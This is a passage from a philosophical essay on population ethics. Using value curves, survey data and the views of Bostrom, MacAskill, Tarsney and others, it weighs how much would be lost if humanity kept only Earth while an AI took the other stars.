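These results depend on how people value extra years. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. In one of his models, each extra year is therefore worth less as life gets longer, with a curvature of 0.26 from health economics. On that assumption alone, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to 93%.

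People may also care less about later years. If they discount the future by 3% a year, as in several of Bostrom's models, an expected 1,400 years is worth 98% as much as living forever. Someone who discounts at that rate would gain almost nothing from the trillions of years that Nesov has in mind. Without any discount, a trillion years is worth about 700 million times as much as 1,400.

Bostrom describes another view, the "full cup" view, on which people have little to gain from living far beyond 70. He rejects it and suspects that it appeals to people because old age now brings illness and loneliness. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

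Even people who lived for 1,400 years on average would benefit little from other galaxies. At that death rate, the last of the eight billion would die after roughly 30,000 years. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and 2.5 million to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, so people who stayed on Earth would all be dead long before anyone could arrive there. People alive today could benefit from other galaxies only by travelling at close to the speed of light or by becoming much harder to kill, perhaps as digital minds with backup copies. Bostrom leaves that last possibility out of his estimate.

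In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Nesov argues that humanity could wait 1,000 years to build superintelligence and still obtain far more than a sliver of the universe, so the case for haste has to put the health of people alive today ahead of humanity's whole future. A narrow person-affecting view supports that priority, since without new medicine everyone alive today would die during the wait. Nesov replies that these people could try cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. He takes its unpopularity as a sign that few people act on this argument.

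### Which versions still count the stars as a loss

Narrow views have trouble with future generations on Earth as well as with lives elsewhere. Suppose people make a deal with an AI that gives them luxury for 50,000 years but leaves the planet barely habitable afterwards. The deal changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live on the ruined planet would never have existed without it. If their lives are still just worth living, the deal is not worse for any of them. It is not worse for people alive today either, because they will have died by then. Yet the deal seems clearly wrong. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and it arises whenever a choice affects both how well future people live and which people they are.

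Some philosophers accept that such a deal wrongs nobody. On their view, once the people who would exist either way have died, it hardly matters how pleasant Earth is, as long as life there remains worth living. Others conclude that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. They then have to decide whether the number of future lives matters as well as their quality. If it does, they may end up close to the total view.

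A third group widens the person-affecting view so that it counts benefits to whoever will exist. If being created with a good life is a benefit, and all such benefits add up, then settling the galaxies would benefit an enormous number of people, and losing the galaxies is almost as bad as on the total view. A more cautious wide view matches people in one future with people in the other, as though each pair were the same person, and ignores anyone left over. On this view, the ruined planet is worse than a healthy one because its people fare worse than their counterparts, but billions of additional galaxies full of equally happy people add no value.

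In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) looks for an answer by comparing our reason to make people happy with our reason to keep promises, which applies only once we have made one. We don't need to create extra people in order to make them happy, just as we shouldn't make extra promises in order to keep them. But someone who is going to create a person anyway has reason to prefer the better life. For an Earth-only future, this view implies that ruining the planet for later generations would be wrong, but that empty galaxies would not be a loss.

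Frick defends the procreation asymmetry, the idea that we have strong reason not to create a miserable life but no reason to create a life just because it would be happy. Caviola and colleagues note that one can derive a similar asymmetry about the value of outcomes by assuming that existence can be worse for someone than never existing, but never better. On this assumption, a larger future can be worse because it contains more miserable lives. Suppose that 10³⁶ people live in the Milky Way and only one in a billion is miserable. That makes 10²⁷ miserable lives, ten trillion times the total number of lives in Greaves and MacAskill's scenario for biological humans on Earth. If happy lives can't make up for them, an Earth-only future could be much better than settling the galaxy.

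| View | Are lives never created elsewhere a loss? | What matters most in an Earth-only future |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | No | How people who exist either way fare |
| Wide, adding up all benefits | Yes, nearly everything | The number of good lives and how good they are |
| Wide, matching people across futures | Only if those lives would have been better | How good life on Earth is |
| Asymmetry | No, if happy; avoiding miserable ones is a gain | How much misery there is, on Earth or elsewhere |

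By the same reasoning, extinction might seem better still, because some people on Earth will also have miserable lives. In an abstract published by the Global Priorities Institute, Andreas Mogensen argues that this conclusion misunderstands the sense in which adding happy lives is neutral. Happy lives might, for instance, compensate for miserable ones without giving anyone a reason to create more happy lives. If so, neither an Earth where nearly everyone flourishes nor a well-run galaxy need be worse than having no people at all.

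### From extinction to confinement

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes between the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths involved in the process. On these views, there would be nothing bad about extinction if everyone freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered as a result. On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because of what is missing from the world afterwards.

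The distinction carries over to an Earth-only future. Someone who holds an equivalence view would ask how the AI took the other stars. If it killed a million people in the process, those deaths are the tragedy, along with any harm to the survivors. If it took the stars without hurting anyone, the fact that humans never live there is not a further loss. (Losing control of one's future might itself be a harm, however comfortable life is.)

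On further-loss views, how bad it is to keep only Earth depends on what the further loss is. Someone who mourns the astronomical number of happy lives that extinction would prevent has nearly as much reason to mourn if people survive on only one planet. Others worry about losing art, friendship and humour, leaving science unfinished, or having nobody left to remember the dead. An Earth-only future could avoid all of these losses. Some people fear that the universe would lose its only beings capable of acting for moral reasons, and one inhabited planet is enough to prevent that too. Transhumanists, who hope that people will use technology to become far more capable beings, would lose any forms of life that need more matter than humanity keeps.

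Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger one ends humanity's future. In an Earth-only future nobody needs to die, but nearly all the lives that might have followed elsewhere never happen. On an equivalence view, this future is close in value to peace, but on the total view it is close to the war that kills everyone.

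### What people think about adding happy lives

Philosophers have often treated Narveson's neutrality as common sense. Caviola and colleagues tested whether the public agrees. In one study, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy overall. They rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more extremely happy or extremely unhappy person, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. The average was 5.06 for the happy person and 3.08 for the unhappy one. On average, participants saw adding a happy person as an improvement, about as large as the harm from adding an unhappy one.

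A second study of 369 Americans varied the starting population and showed each participant only a happy or an unhappy addition.

| Starting population | Adding a happy person | Adding an unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

The results for the empty world are especially useful, because participants could not have been thinking of benefits to the new person's parents or neighbours. Participants could answer that the question made no sense or that they didn't know, but fewer than 2% did. The samples came from online panels in one country, and the researchers did not preregister either study. The answers weaken the claim that neutrality is obvious, but they can't settle which view is correct, because most participants had probably never thought about the question before.

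The evidence on the asymmetry is mixed. In another of the experiments, participants thought it better for a population to exist only if at least about 62% of its people were happy, even though the happiness and suffering were equally intense. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a pilot survey in which people wanted roughly 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. The Center suggests that people might feel the same about settling space, but says researchers would need to ask them directly.

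In an earlier experiment, the economist Dean Spears asked participants about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought the prospects of a happy life and of a miserable one both mattered to the decision, and only 15% thought misery alone did. Aaron (2022) objects in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* that confounding factors make the experiment invalid.

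Caviola and colleagues also asked about population size, which is more relevant to an Earth-only future. Participants compared two civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size. The researchers told them that each had several Earth-like planets and no shortages or overpopulation. On a scale where 7 meant a strong preference for the larger civilisation and 4 meant no preference, the score was 5.12 for happy populations of 10,000 against 1,000, 4.33 for 10 million against 1 million, and 3.71 for 10 billion against 1 billion. In the last comparison, then, participants slightly preferred the smaller civilisation. The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million.

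Some participants may have worried about overcrowding despite the instructions, and the study did not specify whether other human populations existed elsewhere. But taken at face value, the answers fit neither Narveson's neutrality nor the total view, because participants valued additional happy people but stopped wanting more well before the population reached that of present-day Earth.

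## Satiable views: Earth may provide most of what matters

Most people would choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. On a narrow person-affecting view they are right, because the people who might have filled the other galaxies don't count. A satiable view supports the same choice while counting every happy life. On this view, each further world of happy people adds less value than the one before, and the total never passes a ceiling. If one flourishing solar system already provides most of that maximum value, no larger future could be good enough to justify the gamble.

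### Where the ceiling lies

One of the simplest curves with a ceiling is

*v*(*r*) = *r*/(*r* + *k*),

where *r* is the quantity of resources that humanity puts to good use and *k* is the quantity that yields half the ceiling. The ceiling itself is 1. While *r* is far below *k*, doubling it almost doubles the value. Once *r* equals *k*, doubling it raises the value from 0.5 to 0.67, and doubling it again only gets to 0.8.

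If *k* is a tenth of the solar system, keeping the solar system is worth 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and all the other stars together could add only about 0.09. If *k* is instead a galaxy of 10¹¹ stars, keeping the solar system is worth 1/(1 + 10¹¹), or about 10⁻¹¹. Value has a ceiling in both cases, but the height of that ceiling determines whether losing every other star is a modest setback or an almost total loss.

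The table applies the formula to a humanity that keeps the Sun's whole output and to one that has only the sunlight falling on Earth.

| Resources that yield half the ceiling (*k*) | Value of keeping the solar system | Value of keeping Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight falling on Earth | almost 1 | 0.5 |
| A tenth of the solar system | 0.91 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| One solar system | 0.5 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
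| 1,000 solar systems | 0.001 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| A galaxy of 10¹¹ stars | 10⁻¹¹ | 4.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| No ceiling (total view) | 5 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻³¹ |

Earth alone can provide most of what matters only if *k* is smaller than the planet's supply of sunlight. It could reasonably be that small. The hundred billion people of common-sense utopia could live comfortably on 1% of that supply. For their society to score 0.8, the figure in Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration, *k* would have to be a quarter of what they use. That is 0.25% of the sunlight reaching Earth, which is still tens of times the energy humanity uses today.

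The exact shape of the curve matters much less than *k*. The curve 1 − 2^(−*r*/*k*) also reaches half its ceiling at *k* but flattens faster. It gives the solar system 0.999 instead of 0.91 in the first case, and 7 × 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹¹ in the second.

Value can have diminishing returns without having a ceiling. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why anyone should prefer a hard limit to a logarithm, which also flattens but never stops rising. If value is ln(1 + *r*/*k*), with *k* again a tenth of the solar system, the solar system is worth about 5% of the whole cosmic endowment. That is far more than 0.001%, so the guaranteed utopia is still better than the gamble. But this is only because the endowment is finite, and a large enough prize would make the gamble better. The reader also pointed out that a logarithm doesn't avoid the repugnant conclusion, the total view's implication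 that a big enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any population of excellent ones. It only requires many more of the barely good lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill set such views aside because they give up separability, as views with a ceiling do, but keep most of the total view's problems with gambles.

### What would justify a low one

Refusing the gamble that opened this section is weak evidence for a low ceiling. On the simple curve, the guaranteed utopia is better than a 0.001% chance of everything as long as *k* is below about 100,000 solar systems. Someone could set *k* at 50,000, refuse the gamble, and still believe that losing the other stars would remove 99.998% of the value humanity could have had.

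Refusing less extreme gambles is more informative. Suppose someone could trade one guaranteed flourishing solar system for an 85% chance of two. On this curve, refusing makes sense only if *k* is below about 0.43 solar systems, which makes the guaranteed solar system worth at least 0.7. Many people would refuse, but perhaps only because they think it wrong to risk everyone's life. If so, their refusal isn't evidence of how much they value the second solar system.

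A better test leaves out the risk. It compares an empty universe with one that has a single flourishing solar system, and then with one that has two. With *k* at a tenth of a solar system, the first solar system adds 0.91 and the second adds 0.04, about a twentieth as much, although its people are just as numerous and happy. Believers in a low ceiling have to explain why the second group's lives add so little, and an aversion to reckless gambles isn't enough to explain it.

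Satiable views also need to specify what the ceiling applies to. A low ceiling can make Earth sufficient only if it limits the value that humanity adds (a difference-making bound), rather than the value of the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations. If the ceiling is too high, it makes no practical difference, because even the entire affectable universe is too small to approach it.

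### Goods and bads

Any real civilisation contains both good and bad things, so someone who believes value has a ceiling has to decide how to combine them. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two methods. Separate aggregation applies the curve to the total of good things and to the total of bad things, then subtracts the second result from the first. Joint aggregation subtracts the bad things from the good ones first, then applies the curve to what is left.

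Their example compares a world with 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad to a world with 5 units of good and none of bad. The figures below use the simple curve with *k* equal to one unit for both goods and bads.

| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad | Better world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5 good, 0 bad |
| Joint | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 10 good, 1 bad |

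Under separate aggregation, the tenth unit of good adds almost nothing because so much good already exists, but the first unit of bad counts heavily because the curve for bads is steep at the start.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find the separate method more natural, but under it a tiny proportion of bad things can greatly lower a large civilisation's score. Suppose humanity has spread to all 10²² stars, and one part in 10²² of its resources goes to bad things instead of good ones. At the Forethought essay's figure of $400 trillion for global wealth, the same proportion of the world's money would be about four millionths of a cent. In that civilisation, though, it is an entire star system. If one star system of good things gets more than halfway to the upper limit, the same amount of bad things gets equally far towards the lower limit, and the whole civilisation scores below 0.5. With *k* at a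 tenth of a solar system, it scores about 0.09.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use this to argue that near-best futures are hard to reach even when value has a ceiling. They don't draw out the implication for Earth-only futures, which is that being small is an advantage on this kind of view, since a small society can come close to the limit on goods without producing many bads. If humanity keeps only the solar system and 1% of its resources go to bad things, the goods contribute 0.91 and the bads subtract 0.09, leaving 0.82. If a civilisation across all 10²² stars devotes the same 1% to bad things, goods and bads both reach their limits and cancel out, so its score is practically zero. To match the solar system's score, it would have to limit its bad things to about 2% of a single star system's resources in total.

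That advantage grows if suffering weighs more than happiness. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustration, one of the views that give common-sense utopia 0.8 puts the worst feasible future at −10,000. On that view, a guaranteed utopia is better than attempting the best feasible future if the attempt carries more than about a 0.002% risk of the worst. Even extinction is better once the risk exceeds 0.01%. Moorhouse and MacAskill count this tendency to favour extinction against views with a ceiling on value and a very low floor or none. Setting the floor close to zero creates a different problem. An enormous amount of extra suffering barely lowers the score of a world already near the floor, so a small amount of extra happiness could make up for it.

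Joint aggregation tolerates some bad things in a large civilisation, since only the balance of good and bad matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that it makes a civilisation's score far too sensitive to that balance. Suppose that one unit of good cancels one unit of bad, and that a civilisation has a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of bad ones. Its score is 0, the same as extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one star makes the net total one star system of good, and with *k* at a tenth of a solar system, the score rises to 0.91. Adding one star system of misery instead lowers the score to −0.91. So in a civilisation with 2 × 10¹⁷ stars, what happens around one of them determines whether the whole counts as close to the best possible or as dreadful.

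This objection seems strong when the universe is full of both happiness and misery. It is weaker against someone who uses joint aggregation only to judge one planet or solar system, where a change large enough to shift the score would also be large relative to the whole. But a theory of value should give sensible answers about every possible future, and comparing an Earth-only future with the best feasible one requires judging a very large future.

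### The Saturation View

A low ceiling on value would be easier to accept if it followed from a belief about what is good rather than from reluctance to gamble. One candidate is the belief that a world is good partly because of the range of good things in it. More copies of what already exists should then add less and less value. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by William MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, develops this idea into a formal theory.

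On the total view, the ideal future copies the most efficient kind of life without end. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. He asks readers to compare a world of extraordinarily diverse and excellent lives with an equally large world in which everyone is a duplicate of the happiest person from the first. Most theories favour the duplicates. Raising everyone in the diverse world to the happiest person's level would be better for them, and wellbeing levels would then be the same as in the world of duplicates. Anyone who thinks that only those levels matter must rank the duplicates above the original diverse world.

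Against this, MacAskill points out that few people would choose to relive their single best moment forever, even if they were guaranteed never to feel bored. He also compares lives to achievements and works of art. The first journey to the South Pole was worth more than the thousandth, and Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any of its replicas.

The theory arranges all possible types of experience in a landscape, with similar types close together. Awe at a mountain might lie near awe at the sea and far from the pleasure of a joke. How happy an experience is doesn't affect its position. Each good experience adds "intensity" to its own spot and to nearby ones, in proportion to the wellbeing it contains. A saturation function then converts the intensity at each spot into "illumination", which approaches a maximum but never reaches it. MacAskill compares this to lighting a colour wheel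 with many small lamps, where extra current brightens a dim area a lot but a bright area hardly at all.

In symbols, the value of a world *w* is

*V*(*w*) = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁺(*s*)) dμ(*s*) − ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁻(*s*)) dμ(*s*).

Here *s* is a spot in the landscape, *I*⁺ and *I*⁻ are the intensities of good and bad experiences there, and φ is the saturation function. *C* is the most value the spot could contribute, and the integrals add up the contributions from all spots, using μ to measure the size of each region. The theory is a form of separate aggregation because it treats good and bad experiences separately until the last step. The ceiling exists because φ cannot exceed 1 and the total of *C* over the landscape is finite.

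MacAskill illustrates the theory with a landscape of cells in a three-by-three grid. The middle cell holds experiences with very little wellbeing, good or bad, which add intensity only to their own cell. The other eight hold stronger experiences, which spread their intensity equally over their own cell and all adjacent ones, including diagonals. The saturation function is φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), the simple curve from earlier with *k* = 1.

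Suppose a world contains 18 units of wellbeing, all of the type in the middle of the top row. That type reaches six cells, so each gets an intensity of 3 and an illumination of 0.75, and the world is worth 4.5. Doubling the units to 36 raises the value only to 5.1. If half of the original 18 units were instead of the type in the middle of the bottom row, together the two types would reach all nine cells. Each cell in the middle row would still have an intensity of 3, each cell in the other two rows would have 1.5, and the world would be worth 5.85. A world with only the first type stays below 6 however many units it contains, while a world whose types reach all nine cells can approach 9.

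### How much of the landscape one planet could fill

If a single planet could cover most of the landscape, the Saturation View would justify a ceiling on value low enough for an Earth-only future to get most of the way there. The toy model can't show whether a planet could do this, because it has so few cells that any society could reach them all. In the full theory, two of MacAskill's default assumptions suggest that a planet could not.

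"Tiny reach" means that any one experience covers only a very small part of the landscape, at most a fraction τ. So *n* experiences can cover at most *n*τ of it, and covering all of it takes at least 1/τ experiences. MacAskill suggests that coming close to the ceiling would require trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience, which puts 1/τ at 10²⁴ or more.

"Soft saturation" means that copies keep nearly their full value until there are a great many of them. In his replies to readers, also titled *The Saturation View*, MacAskill stresses that a second identical experience adds almost as much as the first. The draft gives the example of a type that needs trillions of trillions of trillions of copies (10³⁶) to get more than halfway to its maximum value. It also gives a family of curves, *x*/(1 + *x*ᵐ)^(1/*m*), that stay straight for longer as *m* increases. When *m* is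 10, the curve is still linear to within one part in 10,000 halfway to its maximum.

These assumptions allow a rough estimate for Earth, though it is an inference and not MacAskill's own. If the hundred billion people of common-sense utopia each have one distinct experience per waking second, 16 hours a day, for a billion years, they have about 2 × 10²⁷ experiences in total. The estimate generously assumes that these are equally good and spread evenly over 10²⁴ types, and it ignores any overlap between neighbouring types. If *c* copies bring a type to half its maximum value, a curve like the toy model's again gives a value of *r*/(*r* + *k*), where *r* is now the number of experiences and *k* is 10²⁴ × *c*.

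| Copies that bring a type to half its maximum (*c*) | Experiences that yield half the ceiling (*k*) | Share of the ceiling that Earth reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁴ | 0.9995 |
| 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 0.7 |
| 1 million | 10³⁰ | 0.002 |
| 1 trillion | 10³⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10³⁶ | 10⁶⁰ | 2 × 10⁻³³ |

Earth does very well if a handful of copies is enough. If saturation is as gradual as in MacAskill's example, Earth would achieve almost nothing, but the larger civilisation could still come close to the ceiling. If every galaxy held as many digital lives as Greaves and MacAskill's figures allow for the Milky Way, and each life lasted a century at the same rate of experience, there would be about 4 × 10⁶⁴ experiences.

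The Saturation View puts a ceiling on value, but it doesn't necessarily support the preference for a guaranteed utopia. MacAskill finds that a sure thing is better than a long shot when the long shot's probability is below the sure thing's share of the maximum value. With the softest saturation in the table, Earth's share is 2 × 10⁻³³, so a 0.001% chance of filling the landscape would be enormously better than keeping Earth. Forethought's draft compares the total view to Newtonian mechanics, which is roughly right in normal conditions and wrong only in extreme ones. For a softly saturating landscape of this size, the total view is still roughly right for a whole planet over a billion years.

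The estimate also depends on treating experiences as the units. If whole lives were the units, a steady population of a hundred billion people, each living for a century, would produce only 10¹⁸ lives in a billion years. With 1/τ at 10²⁴, those lives could cover at most a millionth of the landscape, no matter how quickly each type saturated. MacAskill leans towards experiences for a different reason. If lives were the units, it could be better to help someone with a highly unusual life than someone worse off whose life resembled many others, even when the ordinary person would benefit more.

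Experiences on Earth also wouldn't be spread evenly across the landscape of possible experiences. MacAskill writes in his replies that a future full of joyful and highly diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of possible value if all of them were inspired by human life, with nothing resembling an AI or an alien. If experiences of that kind cover a tenth of the landscape, adding more people who have them can't raise the total above a tenth of the maximum value. People on Earth could exceed that limit by creating minds less like their own, many of which might fit on one planet, but experiences that need a mind larger than a planet would stay out of reach.

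Nobody knows how finely to divide the landscape. Another reader of Forethought's newsletter imagined a person who experiences every major kind of good, from friendship and romance to scholarship and athletics. If the landscape has only broad regions, a society of such people would cover most of it, as would one happy planet. If the divisions are very fine, an ascetic who makes only one kind of painting adds something that this person's life lacks. The reader worried that, in that case, collecting variations for their own sake would count as valuable under the theory.

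MacAskill's answer to questions of this kind limits how much we can learn about Earth from the theory. He says that types and distances need not correspond to anything independent of ethics, and that considered judgements about value can determine how to draw the landscape. This is a legitimate way to build a theory, but someone who draws a small landscape because one planet seems good enough can't then use the theory to show that one planet is good enough.

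Elliott Thornley rejects the starting point. He argues that moving from the world of duplicates to the diverse one makes somebody worse off and nobody better off, since no one experiences the variety of the whole. MacAskill replies that the value lies in the pattern, as it might with great art or an unspoilt environment, and that a person can sensibly accept a less than perfect moment for a richer life. The analogy with a single life helps only if we are willing to treat separate people like parts of one life, and two people who never meet do not share a richer life just because their pleasures differ.

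MacAskill considers suffering the greatest difficulty. If there is a limit to how bad suffering can be in total, as there is to how good happiness can be, then in a world that already contains enough of some kind of suffering, adding more hardly matters, and a single barely happy life could compensate for any amount added. If the badness of suffering instead grows without limit, a tiny chance of a vast amount of it outweighs any utopia, which brings back the fanaticism that the limit on value was meant to prevent.

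### Average and variable-value views

According to average utilitarianism, one population is better than another if its members are better off on average. A planet of people at a wellbeing level of 100 is therefore exactly as good as 20 billion galaxies of people at 100. An Earth-only future is worse only if people elsewhere would have been happier, for example because they had the resources to become much larger minds. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, class the average view as non-additive, meaning that the value of a world is not the sum of each individual's contribution. They contrast it with additive views, such as the total view, which support arguments from astronomical scale.

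Few philosophers accept the average view, because it has bizarre consequences. If ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, then on this view adding another ten billion at 90 makes the world worse, although every new life is wonderful and nobody else is affected. Adding one person in torment at −100 lowers the average by only 0.00000002, so it would be better to create the tormented person than the ten billion happy ones. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion. And if everyone alive were in torment at −100, creating more people at −90 would be an improvement.

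Variable-value views are designed to combine the attractive features of the total and average views. In a small population, extra happy people add nearly as much value as they do on the total view. As the population grows, size matters less and the average matters more. One simple version multiplies average wellbeing by *n*/(*n* + *h*), where *n* is the number of people and *h* is the population size at which value reaches half its upper limit for a given average. Suppose *h* is ten billion. If a billion people have a wellbeing of 100, adding a billion more at 50 raises the value from 9.1 to 12.5. If a hundred billion people have a wellbeing of 100, adding a hundred billion more at 50 lowers it from 91 to 71.

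If *h* is ten billion, the 10¹⁴ future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's scenario for biological humans on Earth provide 99.99% of the value that size can contribute, but if *h* is 10²⁰, they provide only a millionth. The general idea doesn't determine which *h* is right. The Americans whose median ideal for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people would presumably choose a low *h*.

A variable-value view avoids the repugnant conclusion. With *h* at ten billion, the combined value of lives at a level of 1 never exceeds 1, however many there are, while ten billion people at 100 are worth 50. In a talk about the paper, Tarsney describes such views as "asymptotically averageist", meaning they approach the average view as populations grow. In large populations they therefore share its problems, including the sadistic conclusion.

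On both kinds of view, the value of creating new people also depends on people nobody can now affect. A standard complaint is that a couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Suppose that *P* people have already lived, and that *F* future people will all be better off than the past average, by the same amount wherever they live. If extinction now scores 0 and an unlimited future at the same level scores 1, then on the average view the future scores *F*/(*F* + *P*). This is the same curve, with the number of past lives in place of *k*. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, so 10¹⁴ future lives on Earth would score 0.999. This figure assumes that the average includes only human beings.

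## Does satiation survive in a very large universe?

On a satiable view, one flourishing planet can provide most of what matters only if humanity starts near the bottom of the curve, where the first units of value count for most. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, other civilisations may already have moved the total far up the curve. Moorhouse and MacAskill think they very likely have. On leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of a whole that could even be infinite, so a vast number of alien civilisations probably exist. Even the best feasible future for humanity would then add little to what they have produced, and so would cover only a short stretch of the curve. A short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so value would rise roughly in proportion to resources, as it does on the total view.

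The curve *f*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1) shows the effect. If nothing of value exists yet, adding 1 unit raises the value from 0 to 0.5 and adding 1,000 units raises it to 0.999, so the small addition adds about half as much value as the large one. If 1,000,000 units already exist, adding 1 unit raises the value by about 10⁻¹² and adding 1,000 units raises it by about 10⁻⁹, so the small addition adds about a thousandth as much.

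More generally, if the curve is *x*/(*x* + *k*) and *b* units already exist, adding *r* more raises the value by

*kr* / [(*b* + *k*)(*b* + *k* + *r*)].

This is the original curve with *b* + *k* in place of *k*, multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on *r*. So value elsewhere affects humanity's choices just as a larger *k* would. The table starts from the case that most favoured Earth-only futures, where *k* is a tenth of a solar system.

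| Flourishing solar systems elsewhere | Value of keeping the solar system |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| One | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 |
| A galaxy of 10¹¹ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| As many as in humanity's best feasible future (2 × 10²¹) | 10⁻²¹ |
| A thousand times as many again | 5 × 10⁻²² |

A single flourishing system elsewhere nearly halves the score. Once there are about 100,000 such systems, a 0.001% chance of the best feasible future is better than a guaranteed solar system. The last row matches the total view.

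### When the curve stays bent

This argument depends on the choice of curve. It works for the simple curve because that curve's bend becomes gentler as the total grows, but not every curve with a ceiling behaves this way. On the curve 1 − 2^(−*x*/*k*), adding *r* units to an existing *b* raises the value by 2^(−*b*/*k*) × (1 − 2^(−*r*/*k*)). Value elsewhere shrinks every possible gain by the same factor, so the gains keep their proportions. If *k* is a tenth of a solar system, keeping the solar system is worth 0.999 however many others flourish. A stretch of this curve is nearly straight only if it is much shorter than *k*, and a solar system is ten times *k*.

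Uncertainty causes more trouble for the argument, even on the simple curve. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the universe is otherwise empty and a 99% chance that it already contains 1,000,000 units. The expected gain is about 0.005 from adding 1 unit and 0.01 from adding 1,000, so the small addition is again worth about half as much as the large one. Nearly all of both gains comes from the unlikely case in which humanity is alone, because only then can humanity change the total much. The same happens with the figures in the table. If there were even a one-in-10²⁰ chance that nobody else exists, and the only alternative were the crowded universe in the last row, the solar system would still score about 0.91.

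Someone who accepts a low ceiling on the value of the universe, and who maximises expected value, should therefore act almost as though humanity were alone unless she is extraordinarily sure that it isn't. This preserves the case for valuing Earth-only futures highly, but the same reasoning can lead to conclusions that are hard to believe. Forethought's draft on the Saturation View gives an example for views that also have a floor on value. Suppose it is equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty or that it already contains an enormous amount of suffering. You can do nothing, or take an option that creates one barely happy life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. Maximising expected value favours taking the option, because the extra suffering hardly lowers a total that is already near the floor.

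### How averages come to behave like sums

Tarsney and Thomas prove a related result for the average view and several others. They use "background population" to mean the individuals who will exist whatever we choose. If this population is large enough, the average view ranks one option above another whenever a critical-level view does, where the critical level is the background population's average wellbeing. On this critical-level view, a new life adds value only if its wellbeing is above that average.

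The reason is simple. Suppose *N* individuals already exist with an average wellbeing of *c*, and we add *n* people with an average of *a*. The overall average changes by

*n*(*a* − *c*)/(*n* + *N*).

The numerator is the value of the new people on the critical-level view. If *N* is far larger than any *n* we could choose, the denominator is about the same for every option, so the options rank in order of their numerators.

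How large *N* must be depends on the options. Let *V* stand for an option's value on the critical-level view. If option X has a higher *V* than option Y, the average view is sure to agree that X is better once

*N* > (*n*ₓ*V*ᵧ − *n*ᵧ*V*ₓ)/(*V*ₓ − *V*ᵧ).

With no background population, the average view favours 10¹⁴ people on Earth with a wellbeing of 101 over 10³⁶ people across the Milky Way with a wellbeing of 100. If the background average is 0, the formula implies that the average view favours the galaxy once there are more than about 10¹² background lives, because the people on Earth are too few to raise the average as much.

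The same thing happens to many other views that don't simply add up the value of each life.

| View | What it approaches | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Critical-level view | The background average stays fixed as the background grows |
| Variable-value | The same critical-level view | The same, but no single formula says how large the background must be |
| Total or average wellbeing minus a penalty for inequality | An additive view, usually one that gives priority to the worse off | The background's whole distribution of wellbeing stays fixed, and the penalty varies smoothly with the distribution |
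| Rank-weighted, with weights that level off above zero | Total view | Nobody we add is worse off than the worst-off in the background |
| Rank-weighted, with weights that shrink geometrically to zero | No additive view | |

Rank-weighted views give less weight to a person's wellbeing the more people are worse off than them. The version in the last row escapes the result, but it approaches a stranger view, which gives the worst-off absolute priority and raises the critical level to the highest wellbeing in the background. If enough people already have a wellbeing of 100, adding someone at 99.9 makes the world worse. Extra galaxies of wonderful lives could then make things worse merely because slightly better lives are common elsewhere. Tarsney and Thomas say this "seems crazy".

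The critical level also determines whether losing the rest of the universe is bad on the average view. If aliens are on average happier than the people who would have lived beyond Earth, adding those people would lower the average, and an Earth-only future could be better than settlement. Tarsney and Thomas imagine total utilitarians in Andromeda who exploit this by breeding quintillions of tiny animals with bland lives and sending proof to average utilitarians in the Milky Way. The animals would pull the background average towards zero, so the average utilitarians would start to act like total utilitarians.

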